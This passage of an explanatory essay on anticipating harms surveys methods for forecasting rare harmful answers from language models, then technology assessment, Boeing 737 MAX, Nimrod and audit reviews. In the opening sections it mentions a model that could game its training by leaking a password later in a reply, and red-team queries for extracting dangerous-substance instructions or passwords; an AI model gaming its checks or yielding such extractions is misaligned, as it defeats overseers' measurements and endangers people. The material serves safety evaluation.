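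They first estimate p, the probability of a harmful answer, for each test query. They then convert it to a score, s = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises, and take the ten highest scores. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record floods and similar events, the highest values in many kinds of data follow one of three patterns. Jones and colleagues assume the pattern in which the logarithm of the share of queries above a score falls in a straight line:

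ln(share of queries scoring above s) ≈ a × s + b

They fit a and b to the ten scores and extend the line. To forecast the most dangerous query among n, they set the share to 1/n and solve for s.

On this line, every tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies the exponent of p by the same factor. Suppose the top 1% of 1,000 test queries each have at least a 10^−6 chance of a harmful answer, and the single worst has a 10^−4 chance. Going from the top 1 in 100 to the top 1 in 1,000 is a tenfold step, and it changes the exponent from −6 to −4, so the factor is two thirds.

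| Number of queries | Exponent | Chance of a harmful answer to the worst query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 6 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 1 in 15 |

Asking each of the 1,000 test queries once would almost certainly have produced no harmful answers. According to the forecast, a million queries will probably include one that gets a harmful answer about once in every 15 times it is asked.

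Jones and colleagues tested the method on queries designed to extract instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how bad the worst query would be in sets of 10,000 to 90,000. Overall, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, 86% were that close.

The average error over all settings was about a factor of 50, so some of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by more than a factor of 1,000. The absolute errors were small because most of the probabilities were tiny. For safety, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

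These tests covered at most a thousandfold increase in the number of queries. A developer that tested a model on a million queries and then received billions a day would soon exceed that. The method also assumes that test queries and real ones come from the same source, and attackers can undermine that assumption by changing their approach. In most of the experiments, Jones and colleagues calculated the chance that a model would produce one particular harmful sentence, although it could give the same instructions in many other words.

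Angell and colleagues estimate how likely a model is to give any harmful answer. They make a copy of the model less safe, collect its harmful answers, and give each answer less weight the less likely the original model is to produce it. This takes a tenth to a twentieth as many answers as repeatedly asking the original model, but requires access to the model's internal workings. Their estimates for 30% of a set of 7,725 queries accurately predicted the worst risks in the other 70%. This was a fairly easy test, because the second group was little more than twice the size of the first and they split the queries at random, so rewordings of the same question could end up in both.

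Jones and colleagues' method performed worse on a harder test. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, applied it to toxic prompts from real users to forecast the highest chance that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models. In one example, chosen because the error was large, it was about 60 times too low, even though it covered only about eight times as many prompts as it was based on.

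Schwarzer and Niekum give two explanations for such errors. The line may bend beyond the last test query, or real use may include a rare kind of query missing from the test set. In one of their experiments, computer-optimised prompts for extracting a password made up 0.32% of the total. A test set of 44 prompts usually contained none of these, while the 891 prompts representing real use usually contained at least one. If a model's behaviour on common queries reveals little about its behaviour on rare ones, no method that uses only common queries can forecast how the model will respond to the rare ones.

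More precise measurement doesn't remove this difficulty. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, estimate the chance of extremely long or repetitive answers by breaking a rare event into more common steps. For example, they might find the length that a tenth of answers exceed, search among similar prompts for the length that a tenth of those answers exceed, and repeat this once more to reach an event with a probability of one in 1,000. But they generate the prompts artificially, and their estimates varied substantially with the method of generation. They warn against reading the results as rates in real use.

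Schwarzer and Niekum propose training models so that their failures are easier to forecast. In their two main experiments, which used small models, this cut the forecast's average squared error by a factor of 14 to 60 and also made the worst failures less likely. A model trained this way could learn to score well without becoming safer, for instance by revealing a password later in its reply, where the score doesn't count it. They found no such leaks when they checked the trained model's longer replies. However, they tested the trained models only on kinds of task that had appeared in training, so it is unclear whether the forecasts would hold for a kind of failure that the developers hadn't thought to include.

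## Can the social effects of a technology be foreseen before it is widely used?

Some harms can't appear in any test because they come from what people do once a technology is common. A drone company can test a drone's parachute a hundred times before launching its service, but it can't find out how ten-minute delivery affects corner shops until much of a city relies on it. By then, changing the service may be expensive.

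### The dilemma of control

David Collingridge, a British scholar of science and technology, argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, people can still change it, but they don't know enough about its social harms to justify doing so. Yet "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

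Control becomes slow because the technology is entrenched. A pharmacy that has sold its vans and switched to drones can't go back in a week. A successful technology also gains supporters with an interest in keeping it, as Parson points out in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review. Competition can make entrenchment worse. Once every delivery firm assumes drones are the future, they all compete to build a better drone and nobody works on alternatives such as cargo bicycles.

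Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the gases that made refrigerators safe, went through both stages of the dilemma. Andrews gives the dates in *Better anticipating unintended consequences*. A division of General Motors had patents on CFCs by 1930. Scientists confirmed in 1931 that the ozone layer existed, and in 1934 that it protects life from ultraviolet radiation. They didn't discover that CFCs destroy it until 1974, when much of the world's refrigeration depended on them. A reviewer in 1930 would have found an excellent product that didn't burn or react with anything, and could hardly have asked about damage to the ozone layer, because its existence hadn't been confirmed.

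Even so, governments agreed in 1987 to phase out the most damaging CFCs, so entrenchment had slowed control but not prevented it. Parson argues that the dilemma is real but less severe than its starkest versions imply, and that it is mildest when a new technology does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still gives off known gases, because "even disruptive innovation does not disrupt the periodic table of the elements". Regulators usually caught up with such harms, but late, for example after millions of polluting cars were on the road.

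### Why social effects are harder to predict than broken parts

A technology's social effects depend on how people respond to it, unlike the load at which a drone's parachute rope snaps. Those responses can undo part of what the technology was meant to achieve. For example, when cars use less fuel, each mile costs less, so people drive more. According to Parson, this can cancel up to a third of the fuel saved. A car that burns 30% less fuel per mile might therefore cut its owner's total consumption by only 20%.

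People also have to fit a new tool into their existing work. Andrews cites a hospital computer system for ordering treatment that was meant to reduce medical errors. Patient deaths rose significantly after it was introduced because it did not perform as expected in real conditions. An engineer could have checked every component of that system without learning how doctors and nurses would work around it.

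A technology's social effects also depend on other inventions and events. Civilian drones spread as electronics became cheaper, and people used them for wedding photographs and farming. According to Andrews, many military strategists still treated civilian and military drones as separate, and judged drones by the measures they used for aircraft, such as speed and payload. Then Ukraine used cheap commercial drones successfully against the Russian invasion. Some people had asked earlier whether inexpensive drones would make it easier to start a war, so the military use could be imagined. But a reviewer who looked only at a wedding photographer's drone would have had little reason to consider it.

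Some social effects also depend on how widely a technology is used, so studying its first users won't reveal them. The first restaurant in a city to offer drone delivery may win customers from its rivals. Once every restaurant offers it, none has an advantage, but any that stopped would lose customers.

Parson expects social responses to matter most for technologies with many possible uses, such as smartphones and gene editing, especially when they offer a familiar temptation. This may be an immediate benefit with a delayed harm, or a gain for one person that harms everyone else. Reviewers can look for these patterns because temptations and arms races existed long before smartphones.

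### Collingridge's remedy

Collingridge thought people would always make mistakes about technology. He therefore proposed choosing technologies that let people discover mistakes quickly and correct them cheaply, rather than trying to escape the dilemma through better forecasts. He called the cost of remedying a mistaken decision its "control cost". When nobody knows that cost in advance, he preferred options with low fixed costs, since there is less to lose.

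Suppose the drone company can build one large depot for €50 million or ten small ones for €6 million each, €60 million in total. If the noise is intolerable and the company has to scrap the design, it loses €50 million with the large depot but only €6 million if it builds one small depot first. Building small depots therefore saves €44 million if the design is scrapped and costs €10 million extra if it isn't. On average, it is the better choice if the chance of scrapping the design is above 10/54, or about 19%.

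Collingridge applied this reasoning to nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the Space Shuttle. All four came in large units, took a long time to build, needed a lot of capital and depended on specialised infrastructure. These features can make a technology cheaper to run if it works, but they make mistakes slow and expensive to fix. He also advised keeping several technologies available and continuing to monitor those already entrenched.

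Collingridge warned about forecasts that help make themselves true. Planners who fear a shortage of electricity assume generous growth in demand and build large power stations to meet it. Consumers respond to the plentiful supply by using more, which seems to confirm the forecast. He called this the "hedging circle". A correct forecast of this kind is poor evidence that the planners understood how much electricity people would have wanted without the extra supply.

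Genus and Stirling think that researchers often cite Collingridge's dilemma but neglect his remedies. They also find gaps in those remedies. Collingridge wanted the people affected by a technology to have a say, but did not explain how to identify them or how to stop powerful interests from overruling them. His preference for small steps is hard to reconcile with problems such as climate change, which may need large changes quickly.

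A small step may also be too small to reveal the harm. One depot is enough to find out whether residents can sleep, but corner shops might survive the first depot and close after the tenth, when the company has already spent its €60 million.

### Technology assessment

Governments have also tried to improve foresight directly, though for a long time they hardly did. In the 1850s, the US War Department published 13 volumes of surveys of possible railway routes to the Pacific. They described many new species of animals and plants but contained almost nothing about what a railway would do to the West. The railways helped to destroy the bison herds, which ended the way of life of the peoples who hunted them. By 1885 only a handful of wild bison were left.

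Technology assessment is the organised study of a technology's wider effects, usually to advise a government. The US Congress created its Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to provide early indications of the probable benefits and harms of new technologies. Six senators and six representatives, divided equally between the parties, oversaw the office. Its staff consulted panels of outside experts and interested groups and wrote about 750 reports, in which they usually set out several policy options without recommending one. The office had no power to stop a project, and Congress ended its funding in 1995.

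Parson concludes that technology assessment has rarely achieved its original aim of guiding collective decisions about risks in advance. Assessors turned to easier questions or treated the assessment as a procedure to complete. Some later versions, such as constructive technology assessment, bring companies, regulators and critics together while a technology is still being designed. Genus and Stirling note that ordinary citizens can still end up with a secondary role.

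A policy report that offers several options is hard to judge right or wrong. Environmental impact statements are easier to check because they concern particular projects. A law signed in 1970 requires US federal agencies to write one before major actions that could significantly affect the environment, such as building a dam. The statements also cover effects on people, such as noise and crowded schools.

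### How accurate were the impact statements?

In the 1980s, American researchers selected 29 impact statements on projects that included highways, dams, power plants and housing. The statements contained 1,105 forecasts, fewer than a quarter of which included a number. The researchers used records, measurements and interviews to compare 239 predicted effects with what had happened. They counted a forecast as accurate if it was close to the outcome or, in a few complicated cases, arguably close.

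| Kind of effect | Forecasts checked | Accurate | Consistent only because the forecast was vague | Clearly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | 53 | 20 (38%) | 12 | 5 |
| Biological | 33 | 8 (24%) | 9 | 1 |
| Economic | 65 | 10 (15%) | 15 | 3 |
| Social | 88 | 31 (35%) | 28 | 6 |
| All | 239 | 69 (29%) | 64 | 15 |

The remaining forecasts fell in between, for example because an effect was in the right direction but much smaller than predicted.

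The statements look poor or fairly good depending on how one treats the vague forecasts. One statement predicted that local schools in St Paul, Minnesota, would have enough room for children from a new housing development. Enrolment had fallen from almost 600 to about 300, so the forecast would have been correct whether hundreds of children arrived or none. Knowing that there was room was useful, but the forecast hardly counts as a successful prediction of enrolment.

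Some confident forecasts failed. According to a statement on a housing project in Virginia, there was "no possibility" of bullets overshooting a nearby firing range, but in April 1983 stray bullets fired by military police hit several houses and gardens. In Massachusetts, engineers deepened a shipping channel so that larger tankers could use it. The number of deep-draft ships then fell from between 30 and 50 a year to between 15 and 25, because the power station that had received most of them closed. The engineers had been right about the channel itself but had not foreseen the closure.

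The researchers also interviewed 120 people who knew the projects and heard of only three effects that nobody had predicted and five that the statements had badly understated. This suggests that reviewers can list most of the local effects of a familiar kind of project. But people who know a highway interchange may not notice that it contributes to the slow decline of a town centre ten miles away.

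The good result for social effects needs the same caution, because "social" here mostly meant things like school places, noise and the number of homes a road would displace. Those are much easier to predict than how cars would affect American cities.

Audits in other countries gave different figures, partly because they measured different things. *Auditing the Assessment of the Environmental Impacts of Planning Projects* covers 865 predictions from 28 British projects. The auditors could check only 488, and rated 383 of those (79%) as accurate or nearly accurate. If the 377 predictions they couldn't check are counted as failures to give usable information, the share drops to 44%.

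An Australian audit published in 1991 included only numerical, testable predictions. Their average accuracy was also 44%, but this measured how close the predicted quantities came to the real ones, so the match with the British figure is a coincidence. Accuracy averaged 53% when the effect was no worse than predicted, but only 33% when it was worse, which is when residents most needed a good forecast.

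### How accurate were long-range forecasts?

Forecasts about technology in general have a weaker record. Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened. Fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Predictions about the effects of technology were significantly less accurate than those about changes in the technology itself. General technical expertise helped only slightly, if at all, and expertise in the specific subject did not help.

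In 1967, the futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by 2000. For *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast on a five-point scale, from a remarkable success to a complete miss. About 45% counted as accurate, meaning that their average rating was at least "a good prediction of innovation that has materialized". The best-rated forecasts included widespread business use of computers, and the worst-rated included human hibernation for months or years.

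Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, argues that Kahn and Wiener were hugely overconfident. They wrote that they would probably agree with 90% to 95% of the estimates. They also gave odds of up to five to one in favour (83%) for a separate list of less likely innovations, so they presumably thought each item on the main list was likelier than that. But Muehlhauser stresses that many of the forecasts were ambiguous, and nobody had asked other experts in 1967 to predict the same 100 innovations. Without that comparison, it is hard to tell whether 45% was a poor or a respectable result.

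About 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while no other field did better than 50%. Albright asks whether computing was easier to predict because it improved regularly, as in the steady growth in the number of transistors on a chip. That seems plausible, but regular improvement would help much more with predicting a computer's price than with predicting what people will do with it.

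A forecaster can also score well by making only cautious predictions. Luu, who graded the records of well-known futurists, gives the economist Bryan Caplan 100%. Luu attributes this to Caplan's very conservative predictions and his bets against other people's bad ones. Luu was more impressed by the vision of Bill Gates and other early leaders at Microsoft, though their timing was too vague to score. Luu credits their deep knowledge of the field and their constant discussion with other knowledgeable people. This fits poorly with Wise's finding about experts. Perhaps it matters whether experts understand only the technology or also the people who might buy it.

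The history of the telephone supports that explanation. The political scientist Ithiel de Sola Pool led a study of early predictions about it and found that some people had foreseen a good deal. In 1878, when many telephone lines joined only two places, Alexander Graham Bell described to investors a network that would connect homes, shops and factories through central offices, and eventually connect cities. Pool concluded that the best forecasters had thought about the technology and its market together, asking what it could do, what it would cost and who would pay.

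This was only a partial success. Bell was describing a business he hoped to build, so he could help make his prediction come true. The wider effects were harder to foresee because they ran in opposite directions. The telephone helped managers work in city-centre office towers, away from their factories, and it also helped firms and families move to the suburbs. Someone in 1878 could have predicted either effect and been right, without knowing which would matter more. Book and Frontani (2002), in *Forecasting the Internet*, later built on Pool's work in a similar study of the internet.

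### Is there any point in imagining the future?

The philosopher Alfred Nordmann doubts that anyone can anticipate the future except as a variation on what has already happened. Firefighters can train for an aircraft hitting a nuclear plant because aircraft have crashed and plants have burned. But a technology that transforms society would also change the people living in it. In *Responsible innovation, the art and craft of anticipation*, he argues that we can't know how those people will live or what they will value, and that judging their technology by our values is paternalistic.

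Nordmann adds that focusing on the future can make people miss the present. Policymakers who expected new science to determine the world's energy supply overlooked fracking, which was an old idea. He would rather have institutions that adapt quickly, and a good knowledge of history, than detailed scenarios of a new technology's possible effects.

The usual reply is that imagining several futures can be useful even if none of them comes true. Andrews distinguishes prediction, which identifies the most likely future, from foresight, which prepares people for several plausible ones. Kahn and Wiener said much the same in 1967. They thought a projection without surprises could be the most likely of a thousand possibilities and still have less than a 1% chance of coming true. They wanted policymakers to consider a range of futures and so be able to cope with whichever one occurred.

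For example, a city might imagine one future in which drones replace delivery vans and another in which people order more, so the vans stay alongside the drones. Even if neither happens exactly as imagined, a council that has considered both would know to count vans as well as drones, and might avoid selling its loading bays in the first year.

Nordmann doesn't object to imagining different worlds, as long as people treat them as proposals to accept or reject and not as forecasts. A council can decide that it doesn't want drones over its parks without estimating how likely they are to appear there. He and Andrews disagree on a narrower question, whether scenarios also give useful warning. Andrews supports the claim that they do with historical cases, including CFCs and drones, but describes the insights from them as suggestive. The cases don't show that groups who write scenarios make better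 decisions than groups who don't.

### What to ask of a reviewer

A reviewer can reasonably be expected to foresee direct effects of a familiar kind and to calculate them for the project's intended size. If one firm's drones will pass over a house ten times a day and the city expects ten such firms, the reviewer should ask what a hundred flights a day would sound like. The drone noise in Texas was an effect of this kind, as are exhaust fumes, electricity demand, and the number of van drivers whose routes a company plans to replace.

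A forecast can also reasonably be expected to give the likely direction of people's responses, though not their exact size. If delivery becomes cheaper and faster, people will probably order more often. A company that promises less traffic should therefore show that its estimate allows for the extra orders.

Reviewers should look for ways a new technology could help people do things they already want to do. Parson suggests asking "how might people want to use this capability?" People have long smuggled goods into prisons and spied on their neighbours, so a reviewer can ask whether a drone would make either easier without needing a theory of the future. On smuggling, someone who has worked in a prison may be more helpful than another engineer.

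A reviewer can't reasonably be expected to forecast reliably what drones will do to a city's shops over 20 years, because that depends on rents, online shopping, rival inventions and what people come to see as normal. The reviewer can still name a possible effect, choose an early sign of it, such as shop closures in the first district compared with a similar district without drones, and ask who will track it. The city could also issue permits that expire after two years and keep its loading bays until it has the results. If the company says it can't run the service on those terms because it must first build landing pads on every roof, the reviewer has evidence that a mistake would be hard to undo.

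## When a review finds a problem, does the organisation act on it?

An engineer at the drone company may notice that the parachute rope runs over a sharp edge, but people on the street are no safer until someone changes the frame. Managers sometimes argue that such findings don't matter, or file them without acting. Reviewers also sometimes have reasons not to find problems.

### What Boeing assumed about pilots

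Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. On both flights, false sensor readings triggered flight-control software called MCAS. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines tended to push the nose up in some conditions. When a sensor measured too steep an angle between the wing and the oncoming air, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. If the pilots corrected this but the reading stayed high, MCAS pushed the nose down again five seconds later.

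Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, the company assumed that pilots would easily recognise the problem, correct it immediately without exceptional skill, and follow procedures they had memorised. These assumptions were consistent with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). Boeing therefore rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". This rating determined how strict the requirements were for the design, the procedures and pilots' training.

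Boeing tested pilots' reactions in a simulator, but it moved the stabiliser directly instead of simulating a faulty sensor, so the pilots had only one problem to deal with. On the real flights, the sensor's false readings also made the control column shake to warn of a stall, and set off alerts about speed and altitude. None of the three crews who faced this combination reacted as Boeing had assumed, although one landed safely, on the flight before the Indonesian crash.

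A simulator test in late 2012 had already cast doubt on the assumption about reaction times. A Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken activation, a delay he described as "catastrophic"; FAA guidance assumed four seconds. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found the result in at least six internal Boeing documents from 2015 to 2018. Boeing could find no record of having told the FAA. The MAX's chief project engineer said he learned of the test only in 2020, but had always known that a runaway stabiliser would be catastrophic if pilots didn't intervene.

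Boeing also extended MCAS to lower speeds in 2016. Pilots tried the new version in a simulator, and the company kept the "major" rating. Boeing had finished its analysis of single and multiple failures before the change and did not redo it. That June, a Boeing employee wrote in an email that a pilot could fight the software and end up badly out of trim, but did not otherwise consider this a safety problem. Boeing judged repeated activation to be no worse than a single one, but MCAS activated more than 20 times in the Indonesian crash.

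### An estimate of 15 crashes

On 3 December 2018, five weeks after the first 737 MAX crash, the FAA predicted that if Boeing never fixed MCAS, there would be more than 15 fatal crashes and 2,900 deaths over 30 years, as the fleet grew to 4,800 aircraft. The FAA let the MAX keep flying. It had already sent airlines an emergency directive reminding pilots how to deal with a runaway stabiliser, and it expected a fix by July 2019.

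The decision looks less reckless given that most of the 15 crashes were expected far in the future. Fewer than 400 MAX aircraft were flying even by March 2019. If the risk was proportional to the number in service, the FAA's estimate implied only a few per cent chance of another crash before July.

The estimate relied on a weak assumption that only one pilot in 100 would fail to react properly. Two crews had faced the failure in flight by then, and one had crashed. If the true rate were 1 in 100, the chance that at least one of two crews would fail to react properly would be about 2%. Two crews are a tiny sample, and a biased one, because the FAA made the calculation only after a crash. Still, the crash was a reason to try a much higher rate. If half of all crews failed to react properly, another crash before July would have been more likely than not.

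The directive also left out the name MCAS. The FAA's administrator later explained that an unfamiliar name could have confused pilots in an emergency. Mica Endsley, a former chief scientist of the US Air Force, replied that what the pilots saw and felt was quite different from an ordinary runaway stabiliser, and that this slowed their diagnosis. In Ethiopia, flight data suggest that the crew switched off the stabiliser's motor, as the procedure required. But the aircraft was already out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. They then seem to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again.

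Boeing delivered nearly 150 more aircraft between the two crashes. After the second crash, the FAA took three days to ground the MAX, by which time every other country had done so, according to Airlinerwatch's *FAA Ignored Engineers' Advice to Ground* (2023). During those days, an FAA engineer drafted an analysis that put the risk of deaths at 13 times the agency's standard, but managers never reviewed it because the engineer lacked detailed flight data. The FAA's explanation, reported in Phelps's *DOT's Third FAA Review Suggests 'Lessons Learned' From 737 Max*, was that the first data from Ethiopia were too coarse to compare with the Indonesian crash, and that some information suggested MCAS might not be to blame. The FAA had fair reason to be uncertain, but it treated that uncertainty as a reason to keep the MAX flying when it could equally have grounded the aircraft until better data arrived.

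### The Nimrod safety case

On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a British Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan. The aircraft caught fire and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The Ministry of Defence's safety case for the Nimrod, finished the year before, had concluded that the aircraft was safe.

The lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave led the official investigation. According to his report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), the manufacturer BAE Systems and a project team in the ministry drew up the safety case, with QinetiQ as independent adviser. The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, according to an extract in *Normalisation of Deviance* (London Review of Books). Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish".

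In a later speech, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, Haddon-Cave (2017) said that 40% of the risks had not been properly dealt with, including the one that destroyed the aircraft. The ministry still accepted the safety case as complete at a slide presentation. None of the crews or engineers at the Nimrod's home base had helped to write it, and very few of them knew it existed.

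According to the extract in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, the people involved had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. That record was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed, because the aircraft were ageing, the air force was flying them harder than before, and there had been fuel leaks in the 1970s and 1980s.

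Haddon-Cave found the same faults in many military safety cases. The people who wrote them set out to argue that an aircraft was safe instead of asking what might make it unsafe, and auditors checked whether people had followed the process, not whether the argument was sound. A public inquiry into a rail crash at Ladbroke Grove in London had heard similar complaints years earlier. Haddon-Cave still considers safety cases invaluable when people use them properly. He recommended renaming them "risk cases", keeping them short, and giving the people who fly and repair the aircraft a major part in writing them. The paperwork could easily stay the same under the new name, but it would be harder to mislead a maintenance crew about a fuel leak.

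### Companies that reported sound controls

The MAX and Nimrod cases are notorious because people died, so they can't show how often organisations ignore a weakness. Company accounts offer better statistics. Under section 404 of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, US companies must report whether their controls over financial reporting work, and outside auditors check the reports.

Rice and Weber (2012), in *How Effective Is Internal Control Reporting under SOX 404*, studied companies that later had to correct their published accounts and whose errors could be traced to weak controls, so every company in the sample had a weakness to report. According to their summary of the study, only 32.4% had reported one at the time, and the share fell over the years. The rest had declared their controls effective, and their auditors had agreed.

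Like accident records, this sample leaves out weaknesses that someone fixed in time. Rice and Weber accept that their result may not apply to companies whose weaknesses caused no such error. It is also hard to tell from a clean report whether the reviewers missed the weakness or chose not to report it.

Incentives seem to have played a part. Companies were less likely to report an existing weakness if they needed to raise outside money or paid their auditor more for non-audit services. They were more likely to report one if the auditor had put in more effort, or if the company had recently changed its auditor or management. A smaller study, *Why did management and auditors fail to identify ineffective internal controls*, compared 56 companies that had to amend their first reports to admit weaknesses with 344 that had admitted them from the start. It also linked the failures to a larger share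 of non-audit fees. These are correlations, so the fees may not have caused the failures to report, but an auditor who hopes to sell more consulting has a reason not to upset the client.

Honest companies could also fare worse. In later research on 659 companies that corrected their accounts, only 134 had reported weaknesses beforehand, according to Global Compliance News' *Study* (2015). The American Accounting Association, announcing the findings, noted that the companies that had reported weaknesses were more likely to be penalised. The researchers' explanation is that managers who have disclosed a weakness can't plausibly claim later that they didn't know about it. A manager at the drone company who expected the same treatment would have a selfish reason not to ask about the rope.

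### Norway's outside reviewers

Norway has had more success. After a series of scandals over public projects in the 1980s and 1990s, its government made outside review of cost estimates compulsory in 2000 for projects above 500 million kroner, then about €60 million. *The Impact of External Quality Assurance of Costs Estimates on Cost Overruns* (Odeck, Welde and Volden, 2015) describes the procedure. The Ministry of Finance chooses the consultants by competition and excludes anyone who has already worked on the project. The consultants examine the agency's plans and make their own estimate before Parliament votes on the money. Since 2005, outside reviewers have also examined large projects before the cabinet chooses a concept to develop.

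Parliament normally sets the budget slightly below the amount that has an 85% chance of being enough. The agency building the road gets a lower limit, which has about a 50% chance of being enough, and needs its ministry's consent to exceed it. This makes the agency less tempted to spend the reserve.

Odeck and colleagues compared large road projects from before and after the change:

| | Estimated 1993–1999 | Estimated 2000–2012 |
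|---|---|---|
| Projects | 18 | 22 |
| Projects over budget | 13 | 6 |
| Average final cost | 13% over budget | 11% under budget |

Something other than the reviews might have improved Norwegian road-building in the same years. Odeck and colleagues checked this by looking at projects below 100 million kroner, which had no outside review, and found no improvement. Overruns did fall among all projects above 100 million kroner, including some too small for compulsory review. They suggest that better habits had spread to these projects from the reviewed ones. That is plausible, but another change affecting only larger projects would have produced the same pattern.

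An agency can also avoid overruns by asking for too much money. Odeck and colleagues think this happened, because the agencies' estimates were on average 11% above the final cost and the consultants' only 3%. But a budget with an 85% chance of being enough should leave money unspent on an average project. Six of the 22 projects still went over budget, when about three would be expected to, so the budgets were hardly too generous.

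Later evidence is also favourable. *Avoiding Cost Overrun Through Stochastic Cost Estimation and External Quality Assurance* (2022), which covers 96 Norwegian government projects, concludes that outside review combined with better estimation methods can significantly reduce overruns. Costs are easy to review, though, because every finished road has a final cost to compare with the estimate, whereas a warning about a rare accident may look wrong for decades.

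### Who pays, who decides, and when

Norwegian consultants have little reason to please the road agency, because the Ministry of Finance chooses them. Boeing employees, by contrast, did certification work on the FAA's behalf while Boeing paid their salaries. The US transport department's inspector general concluded in 2021 that this arrangement did not ensure enough independence, according to AIN's *Transportation IG Sees Continuing Oversight Weakness at FAA*. The FAA's own engineers could not make up for this, because they did not fully understand MCAS until after the first crash, as The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight, urges further reform* reports.

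Independence doesn't help much if the reviewer lacks knowledge. The Nimrod had an independent adviser, and Haddon-Cave complained of consultants who wrote safety cases without having seen the aircraft. He wanted the armed forces and their regulator to do the work themselves. In Norway, the agency that knows the road makes the first estimate and an outsider makes another, which is a reasonable compromise. The drone company could similarly have its mechanics list the weaknesses and let the city choose someone to challenge the list.

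A reviewer may not need the power to stop a project. Norway's Parliament is free to ignore its consultants' recommendations, but it receives their estimate before it votes. The FAA had the power to ground the MAX. Its estimate of 15 crashes went to a review board in Seattle, and the House committee never established which of the agency's senior leaders had seen it. The FAA's head of aviation safety said he didn't know the details. The inspector general later recommended that the FAA document how it makes such decisions, and HSToday reports that the agency agreed.

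Norway's consultants also report while a road is still being planned and changes are cheap. Boeing, by contrast, had made commitments long before the first MAX crash, when about 240 of the aircraft were in service. The president of the American Airlines pilots' union told Congress that Boeing had designed the MAX to feel like the older 737 so that airlines could save on training. If Boeing had taken its test pilot's ten-second response seriously, it might have had to require more training, which would have weakened that selling point.

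Finally, a clean result means little if the review could not have found a problem. Boeing's simulator tests left out the alarms that made the real emergency confusing, and the Nimrod safety case started from the assumption that the aircraft was safe. Even after the MAX crashes, Boeing "inappropriately influenced" FAA simulator tests of how fast pilots reacted to an MCAS failure, according to a Senate Commerce Committee investigation. The drone company could test its reviewers by hiding a frayed rope among the sound ones. If they miss it, their approval of the other aircraft means very little.

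### Reviews that stop good projects

Reviews can also delay or weaken projects that deserve to go ahead. Miller and Rosenblum, who ran many premortems on American defence strategies, warn about this in *Conducting a Pre-Mortem* (2017). Opponents inside the government can use the results against a plan, for example by telling the secretary of defence that reviewers found a dozen major problems in an hour. Almost any plan would produce such a list, so a long list is weak evidence that the plan is bad. If the list leaks to the press or Congress, the plan can lose support. Participants may also remove everything risky from a plan, or prolong the discussion in a futile attempt to do so, even though a plan with very little risk may also have little benefit.

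Miller and Rosenblum do not say how many good plans are lost this way, and such losses are hard to count. A crash is visible, but nobody can identify the patients who would have received medicine sooner if a drone service had started a year earlier. If people blame reviewers for crashes but never for delays, reviewers will tend to ask for one more test. Requiring them to estimate the harm from a delay, as well as the harm the weakness might cause, would partly correct this.

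Miller and Rosenblum's solution was to hold premortems quietly, in a trusted group, without a written record. They say they held about two dozen and learned something from each. Secrecy probably makes people more candid, and it gives opponents nothing to quote. But if the drone company did the same and a rope later snapped, nobody could establish whether an engineer had warned about it. The company could instead record each weakness and the name of the manager who decided what to do about it, but not the name of the person who raised it.

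## How are AI models reviewed before release, and what have the reviews missed?

AI developers review frontier models, the most capable in existence at the time, before releasing them. Like the drone company, they list dangers, run tests, check safeguards and write a report. But a delivery drone has one job, while people use the same AI model to write poems, plan holidays and design experiments, so its developer can't describe in advance everything people will do with it.

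### From a list of dangers to a release

The review starts with a list of feared harms. Developers usually take this list from their safety framework, a published policy on how the company will handle catastrophic risks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compared the frameworks of the twelve companies that had one at the time. The frameworks tended to focus on categories of harm chosen beforehand, such as cyberattacks and chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

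Suppose a developer worries that its new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon. Its staff test the model for knowledge that an amateur would lack, such as how to solve problems in laboratory work. They then compare the results with a capability threshold, a level of ability at which the company has promised to add certain safeguards. Setting the threshold early helps, as it does with the conditions for a gate review. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) recommends setting thresholds in advance wherever the harm could be widespread and hard to reverse.

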